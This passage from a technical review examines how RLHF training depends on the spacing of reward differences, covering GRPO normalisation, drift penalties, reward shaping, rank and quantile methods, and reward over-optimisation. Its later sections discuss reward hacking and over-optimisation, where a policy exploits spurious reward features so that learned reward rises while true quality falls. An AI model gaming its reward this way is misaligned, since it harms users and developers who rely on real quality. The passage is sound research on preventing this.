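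It is also unclear whose preferences the amounts represent. The proof concerns a developer choosing between models, while a labeller paid about $15 an hour reports what a better answer would be worth to someone in the labeller's position. A patient who might act on a medical answer could value a correction to it far more. On a small test set, labellers agreed about 67% of the time. If this means they agreed on which response was better, the rate is well above the 50% expected by chance, but it doesn't show whether they agreed on the amounts.

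### Other ways to measure strength

No one appears to have published a direct reply to Whitfill and Slocum, but several researchers have looked for cheaper ways to measure the strength of a preference. Afsharrad and colleagues ask raters to grade that strength in words, then learn the boundaries between the grades. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest.

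Ranking the gaps between answers reveals more about the size of a preference than ranking the answers alone. If only their order matters, three answers with scores of 90, 92 and 96 could equally well have scores of 1, 5 and 6. If someone also says that the second gap is larger than the first, that rules out 1, 5 and 6. Under reasonable assumptions, enough judgements of this kind determine the scores up to an affine transformation, which makes them cardinal without anyone having to state a number.

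ResponseRank sorts comparisons by some sign of strength, usually within one annotator's work so that a slow or cautious annotator doesn't distort the order. It then uses a Plackett–Luce model to train the rewards so that stronger preferences get larger gaps. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signs of strength on a dataset in which four people had judged each pair:

| Sign of strength | Effect on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley–Terry |
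|---|---|
| How many of the four annotators agreed | 3.0 points better |
| Whether the annotator called the preference clear or slight | 0.6 points better, which could be chance |
| How quickly the annotator decided | no improvement |

With agreement as the signal, the method also matched Bradley–Terry's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement still measures how reliably people tell two answers apart. All four annotators will reject the misspelled answer as well as the dangerous one. The method therefore seems to estimate Thurstone's unit more efficiently, but it still doesn't measure importance.

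RewardBench 2 tests whether a model picks the right response, so Kaufmann and colleagues also devised a measure of how well a model predicts the gaps between rewards. It is the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps, ignoring which response scores higher. A value of 1 means that the spacing is right up to an affine transformation. Calculating the measure exactly requires the true rewards, which are known only in simulations. ResponseRank recovered the gaps better than Bradley–Terry did in simulations.

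The disappointing result for decision times is surprising because psychologists have often found that people decide faster when their preference is strong. In a common model, noisy evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap until it reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version that gives exactly the Bradley–Terry choice probabilities.

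In that version, a gap of 4.6 produces the better choice 99% of the time and a gap of 9.2 produces it 99.99% of the time. Telling the two gaps apart from choices alone would take hundreds of choices, but decisions with the larger gap take about half as long on average. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times add the most information to choices when preferences are strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) gives a method for using response times that keeps small errors in the timing model from biasing the rewards.

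Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed to measure preference strength in their data because annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair. A simpler task might produce a cleaner signal. Even then, response times would mainly reflect how obvious a difference is. An annotator can spot a misspelling in the first line at once but may need several minutes to look up a drug dose, so a preference based on the more important error could appear weaker.

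Of these signals, only dollar amounts come from asking directly about importance, and researchers can check them for consistency much as Thurstone checked his scale. If someone would pay $3 to move from answer A to answer B and $2 to move from B to C, moving from A to C should be worth $5 to them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single set of values can explain all the dollar amounts that a language model states, and finds that it can't. Whitfill and Slocum did not run such a test on their human labellers.

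## Which training steps depend on the size of a reward difference

Whether wrong spacing does any harm depends on what a developer does with the reward. Best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, needs only the right order. Other uses rely on the sizes of the gaps:

| Use of the reward | What has to be right |
|---|---|
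| Picking the best of n responses | which response scores highest |
| Measuring pair accuracy | the order within each pair |
| Maximising average reward | how gaps compare, within and between prompts |
| Adding scores for several attributes | how a point on one attribute compares with a point on another |
| Trading one prompt against another | how gaps compare between prompts |
| Maximising reward minus a penalty | the size of gaps relative to the penalty |

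The size of a reward difference matters in the last four rows because improvements involve trade-offs. The same network answers every prompt, so training that improves the medical answer in Whitfill and Slocum's proof may make the poem worse. Most methods also penalise the policy for changing.

### Reward minus a penalty

Standard RLHF maximises average reward minus β times the policy's drift, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before training. This problem has an exact solution, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use as their starting point:

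π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving response y, and r(y) is the reward. The solution multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With three equally likely responses, it gives these probabilities:

| Rewards | β | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 0, 1, 6 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 99% |
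| 0, 1, 6 | 4 | 15% | 19% | 66% |

Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, because the rescaling cancels it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Tuning β can therefore correct a wrong unit, but it can't correct uneven spacing. In the last row, a larger β brings the best response back to 66%, but the worst response is much more likely than in the first row.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that the solution for any reward that puts responses in the right order has a higher average true reward than the reference model. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Their average is 1.00 before training, 1.58 after training on the true rewards and 1.99 after training on stretched rewards of 0, 1 and 6. But the stretched rewards also cause about four times as much drift from the reference model. The developer's objective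 subtracts a penalty for this drift, which leaves 1.31 with the true rewards and 0.95 with the stretched ones, slightly worse than the 1.00 without training.

### What GRPO's normalisation repairs

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean) / group's standard deviation

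Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The advantage is a z-score calculated within each prompt, as wine scores can be standardized within each judge, so it removes differences in offset and scale between prompts. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 50, 60 and 70. A reward model therefore does no harm by scoring poems generously or spreading out its scores for code.

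Normalizing rewards by their group's mean and standard deviation preserves uneven spacing. Rewards of 0, 1 and 6 become advantages of −0.89, −0.51 and 1.40, so training discourages the middle response. If the rewards were evenly spaced, the middle response would have an advantage of 0, and training would neither encourage nor discourage it. When a group has only two responses with different rewards, the advantages are always −1 and 1, so only the order of the rewards matters.

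Like z-scores for judges, GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation treats every group as if it had the same spread of quality. If one medical answer is dangerous and the others are fine, while a group of poems differs only in a few rhymes, GRPO gives both groups the same overall weight. This discards the information a developer needs to decide how much one prompt should matter relative to another.

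The division can also magnify trivial gaps. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains models to recommend lists of items, with a reward based on how many people named each item. Suppose one list in a group includes an item that one person out of 40 named, and every other list scores zero. After the division, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 people had named the item. The paper describes this magnification as a worst case. One training run without a control on length diverged, but another with that control went well.

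*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when several rewards are added before the division, the reward with the largest spread dominates the sum. This is the range effect with attributes in place of judges. A variant called GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so the developer's weights apply to standard deviations instead of points. If each group had the same spreads as the whole HelpSteer2 dataset, a point of coherence would count about twice as much as a point of helpfulness, only because coherence ratings vary less.

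### Training without the division

When answers are either right or wrong, the standard deviation depends only on the share that are right. It is largest when half are right, so dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p, where p is the success rate on a question. This transformation keeps success rates in the same order but changes the spacing between them. Raising a question's success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. A developer might want that extra weight on hard questions, but an increase from 98% to 99% gets the same weight.

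Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, a version that drops the division by the standard deviation and a separate division by response length. In their tests on mathematics, it maintained performance and made wrong answers much shorter. Dropping the division by length probably explains the shorter answers, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the standard deviation. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared Dr. GRPO with ordinary GRPO on school mathematics, using a model of 1 billion parameters. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for ordinary GRPO. Its average lead was smaller than the gap between its own two runs.

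Dropping the division also makes the training signal smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the advantages shrink by nearly a factor of three when one response in a group of eight is right. Two runs at the same learning rate, one with the division and one without, therefore differ in the size of their training steps as well as in the balance between questions.

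Forecasting is a better test because the sizes of its rewards have a known meaning. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a policy produces two forecasts, 80% and 90%. The reward is minus the squared error. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores higher by 0.03. If it doesn't, the 80% forecast scores higher by 0.17. On average, the 80% forecast scores higher by 0.01, as it should. GRPO's division makes the two differences equal in size, so the 90% forecast comes out ahead on average because it scores higher four times out of five.

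*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) derives a bias of this kind for large groups too. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained forecasting models under two scoring rules, with and without the division, changing nothing else. Removing the division significantly improved both scores but didn't significantly change the accuracy of the models' top choices. The division had made the models overconfident, which a test of order alone would have missed.

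### Bending the reward on purpose

Some developers deliberately change the spacing. In 2024, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* argued that Bradley–Terry rewards wrongly treat every improvement as equally valuable, however good the response already is. It proposed a log-sigmoid transformation:

new reward = log σ(reward − reward of a reference response)

If the reference response has a reward of 0, raising a response's reward from −2 to 0 adds 1.43 to the new reward, raising it from 0 to 2 adds 0.57, and raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.11. Subtracting the reference reward is essential because the overall level of Bradley–Terry rewards for each prompt is arbitrary, and a high level would otherwise put every response on the flat part of the curve.

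Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several transformations. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters using PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict future rewards. After one pass through the data, an AI judge compared the trained models with the starting model, with an adjustment for length:

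| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Minus the running mean, divided by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one running standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled so that the lowest and highest rewards so far are 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Fu and colleagues recommend the sigmoid version, σ(reward − reference reward). They conclude that a reward should have limits, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. The table supports the first point better than the second. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and mapping the lowest and highest rewards to 0 and 1, are both linear rescalings. At any one moment, neither changes the relative sizes of the gaps. Yet the first method collapsed, while the second did almost as well as the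 sigmoid.

The overall strength of the reward relative to the penalty therefore seems to matter more than the shape of the reward curve. In another of their experiments, a larger penalty on drift also improved the win rate. Either of the same two explanations could explain why Raj's training run with corrected rewards held up for longer than the original.

The near-zero win rates come from models that had already collapsed, so they don't show the best each method could do. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid had little effect on the best win rate a model reached during training. Its main benefit was a longer period during which training could be stopped and still produce a good model. The effect was also smaller with GRPO, which they attribute to the absence of a critic. GRPO's division may be another reason, since it already cancels changes in the overall size of rewards.

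### Ranks, quantiles and thresholds

The rank-based method in *GOPO* gives the best response in each group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, spacing the others equally in between. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 therefore produce the same training signal as rewards of 0, 1 and 6. But rewards of 5.00, 5.01 and 9.00 also produce that signal, because ranking puts equal steps between responses, just as it does between wines.

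The experiments trained models of three sizes on summarising, chat and following instructions. For summarising and chat, an AI judge compared responses generated at three randomness settings. At the end of training, it preferred GOPO's responses to GRPO's in 49% to 59% of comparisons, depending on the model, task and setting. GOPO also reached GRPO's best average reward on new prompts in about half as many steps. Part of this speed may come from larger updates. With groups of eight, GOPO's advantages are typically about 30% larger than GRPO's, and the paper links the larger updates to faster progress. Scaling up GRPO's advantages by the same amount would show how much of the speed comes from update size.

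*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each reward with a quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. This also makes it easy to calculate the number that rescales the probabilities to 100%, which is needed to fit the exact solution directly. That number is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and a few rare, high rewards dominate it. If rewards follow a bell curve and β is 0.1, estimating it reasonably well would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the original rewards were, so with quantiles as rewards, the average of e^(r/β) is always β(e^(1/β) − 1).

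They compared QRPO with DPO and with REBEL, which trains on the actual differences between rewards. The figures for chat are win rates adjusted for length:

| Model and task | DPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, chat, first dataset | 47.7% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, chat, second dataset | 39.4% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, chat, first dataset | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral, chat, second dataset | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
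| Llama, share of programming tests passed | 30.2% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

QRPO beat REBEL in every row, even though REBEL used the sizes of the reward differences. The methods also differ in that REBEL learns from pairs of responses and QRPO from single ones, but the results still make it hard to argue that reward sizes are indispensable. On the first chat dataset, QRPO compared each response with just one response from the reference model, so its reward could only be 0 or 1.

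*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) keeps an AI judge's scores from 1 to 10 but treats each one as a series of thresholds. For each threshold, the method checks which responses reached it and normalises those yes-or-no results within the group. It then adds up each response's results across all the thresholds. Without the normalisation, this sum would be the original score, but normalising makes the value of reaching a threshold depend on how many responses in the group reached it.

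They do this because the scores are noisy. For each of 1,000 prompts, they had an AI judge score eight responses 16 times each. The median agreement between the resulting rankings was only 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same response could receive a 2 one time and a 10 another. In GRPO, one stray 10 changes the mean and standard deviation for the whole group.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the better version of ODRPO scored higher than GRPO on tests of factual accuracy (20.0% versus 19.0%), chat (58.1% versus 56.9%) and instruction following (66.1% versus 64.8%). These gains are small, and some may come from the extra weight this version gives to higher thresholds and to thresholds that about half the group passes.

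### Maximising the chance of winning

Another option is to drop the score and maximise the probability, P, that a response beats one from a reference model. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that any measure of a policy must be an average of some increasing function of P if it is consistent with preference data and weights prompts and responses by how often they occur. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the average reward used in ordinary RLHF is one such measure, because it equals the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) plus a constant.

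The choice of function is therefore another choice of spacing:

| Improvement | Win probability, P | ln P | ln(P / (1 − P)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 60% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| From 89% to 99% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.50 |

The second improvement raises average reward six times as much as the first, but both raise average win probability equally. Fu and colleagues' sigmoid reward belongs in the first numerical column because, under the Bradley–Terry model, it equals the probability of beating the reference response.

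Zhang and Ranganath trained a small language model with all three functions on two datasets, using four penalties and three ways of estimating preferences. The best win rates on one dataset were 70.5% for average reward, 69.9% for win probability and 67.0% for the logarithm of win probability. On the other, they were 66.7%, 66.7% and 63.1%, in the same order. No function was consistently ahead, and the reduction in loss during training predicted the win rate better than the choice of function did. The results were so erratic that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of spacing.

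Like any measure based on choices, win probability also doesn't show how much an improvement matters.

### Errors at the top of the scale

Over-optimisation begins when pushing the learned reward higher starts to lower real quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2023, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the formula they fitted to best-of-n sampling:

change in quality = a√D − bD

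D measures the distance from the starting model and grows roughly with the logarithm of n. As D increases, quality rises to a peak, then falls, returning to its starting level when D is four times its value at the peak.

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of rewards, yet it can also over-optimise, so wrong spacing can't be the only cause. On a single prompt it can't be a cause at all, because if the order is right, weakening the penalty shifts probability from worse responses to better ones, and average quality can only rise. Quality can fall only if the reward model ranks some bad response too highly.

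*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses of quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference model produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious score. If only the third response earns the spurious score, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Average quality starts at 0.74, rises to 0.82 when β is 0.1 and falls to 0.47 when β is 0.02.

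The spacing between rewards determines how soon average quality falls. If the third response had a reward of 1.14 instead of 0.64, the order would be the same, but average quality would already be down to 0.43 when β is 0.1. Limits on rewards help, perhaps because they restrict how far the reward of a wrongly favoured response can exceed the others.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that errors among the highest rewards do most of the harm. They assume that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among the reference model's responses, and that the learned rewards have the same spread but may be in the wrong order. Their formula then gives the win rate against the reference model:

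| β | No errors | Order of the worst half reversed | Order of the best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

As the penalty weakens, errors in the worst half of responses stop mattering because the policy rarely gives those responses. Errors in the best half eventually cancel almost the entire gain. However, the calculation covers only errors in order. It assumes that the learned rewards have the same spread as the true ones, so if the order is right, the rewards must be equal, and errors purely in spacing cannot occur.

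Their experiments used rubrics that an AI model had refined by comparing pairs of responses, either from a good model or from a better one. Another AI model's verdicts stood in for the truth. On health questions, one refinement of each kind gave these results:

| Rubric | Accuracy on weaker pairs | Accuracy on stronger pairs | Trained policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not refined | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% |
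| Refined with a good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% |
| Refined with a better pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% |

The accuracies come from a broader set of prompts and count ties as errors, so they can fall below 50%. The better pair helped most where accuracy matters in theory, and it produced the better policy. With longer training, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined, while repeated refinement with varied, strong responses delayed the decline. Accuracy and results didn't match perfectly, since the rubrics that produced the best policies were slightly less accurate on stronger pairs than the runners-up, at 47.9% against 49.2%.

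*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives a rival account, in which reward models overrate responses unlike those in their training data and the policy produces more of these as it changes. The two accounts overlap because a starting model rarely writes excellent responses, so the reward model's training data contains few of them. Either way, the reward model needs to be accurate on the responses that training will favour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about reward models that predict existing comparisons well.

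*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that over-optimisation decreased with each round of collecting new comparisons from the latest policy and retraining, although the improvements began to level off after three rounds.
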